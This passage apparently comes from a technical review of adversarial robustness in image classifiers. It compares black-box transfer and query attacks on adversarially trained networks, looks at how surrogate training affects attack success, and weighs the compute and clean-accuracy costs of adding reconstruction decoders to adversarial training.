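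They then tested attacks on stronger defences, two adversarially trained networks. The table gives the success rates. LGV is a transfer attack that continues a surrogate's training to collect many variants of it. BASES and TREMBA combine surrogates with queries, and Square uses only queries. The surrogates in this test had standard training.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack (white-box) | 43.84% | 25.98% |
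| LGV | 2.92% | 1.03% |
| BASES | 2.83% | 1.26% |
| TREMBA | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| Square | 16.05% | 8.65% |

Even if a reconstruction loss made the Swin-L immune to every perturbation transferred from a standard surrogate, fewer than 2% of images would benefit. Killian and colleagues used a plain convolutional network as their surrogate, so adversarial training already provides almost all of the kind of protection they reported, at least at this budget.

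Attacks on robust targets succeed more often when the surrogate is adversarially trained. Against the Swin-L, the success rate of BASES rises from 1.26% to 12.55%, and that of GHOST, a transferred attack that randomly alters the surrogate's internal connections, rises from 0.53% to 8.16%. Averaged over attacks and robust targets, the increase is about 6.4 percentage points. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, an adversarially trained surrogate lowers the average success rate by 35 points. The surrogate should therefore be trained similarly to the target, as the earlier analysis of gradient angles suggests.

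A high AutoAttack score does not guarantee an equally good black-box result. The second-ranked defence in Djilani and colleagues' test combines a robust network with a standard one. It did worse than much simpler adversarially trained networks against several transferred attacks, probably because the perturbations were computed on standard surrogates and so also worked against its standard network. A reconstruction loss could also change black-box and white-box robustness by different amounts, so an experiment that adds one to adversarial training should measure both. The experiment would need adversarially trained surrogates and the Square attack, because attacks from standard surrogates leave almost no room for improvement.

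### Costs in computing and clean accuracy

Li et al. and Xian et al. both use ten attack steps per batch in adversarial training, and each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. With the final pass that updates the weights, adversarial training takes about 11 times as much computation as standard training.

A decoder adds little computation to adversarial training. The attack follows only the classification loss, so the decoder runs once per batch, during the weight update. If the decoder needs as much computation as the classifier, the total rises from 11 units to 12, or by 9%. In standard training, the same decoder would double the computation. Xian and colleagues' constraint has to run at every attack step, and training with five steps of searching for z takes 18% longer than training without the search.

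The effects on clean accuracy also differ. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 scores 76.52% and an adversarially trained one scores 64.02%, a drop of 12.5 points. The 2023 method lowers the clean accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 by 2.3 points. In Killian and colleagues' controlled comparison, the reconstruction loss changed clean accuracy by less than a point in either direction. Adding Li and colleagues' autoencoder to PGD training lowered it by 1.4 points.

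The decoder adds little computation, so even a small gain in robust accuracy could justify using it. The computation in a WideResNet grows roughly with its depth times the square of its width, so a WideResNet-70-16 needs about 6.4 times as much as a WideResNet-28-10 to train and run, for a gain of 3.4 points of robust accuracy. A decoder that reliably added one point and made training 9% longer would give a larger gain relative to the extra computation.
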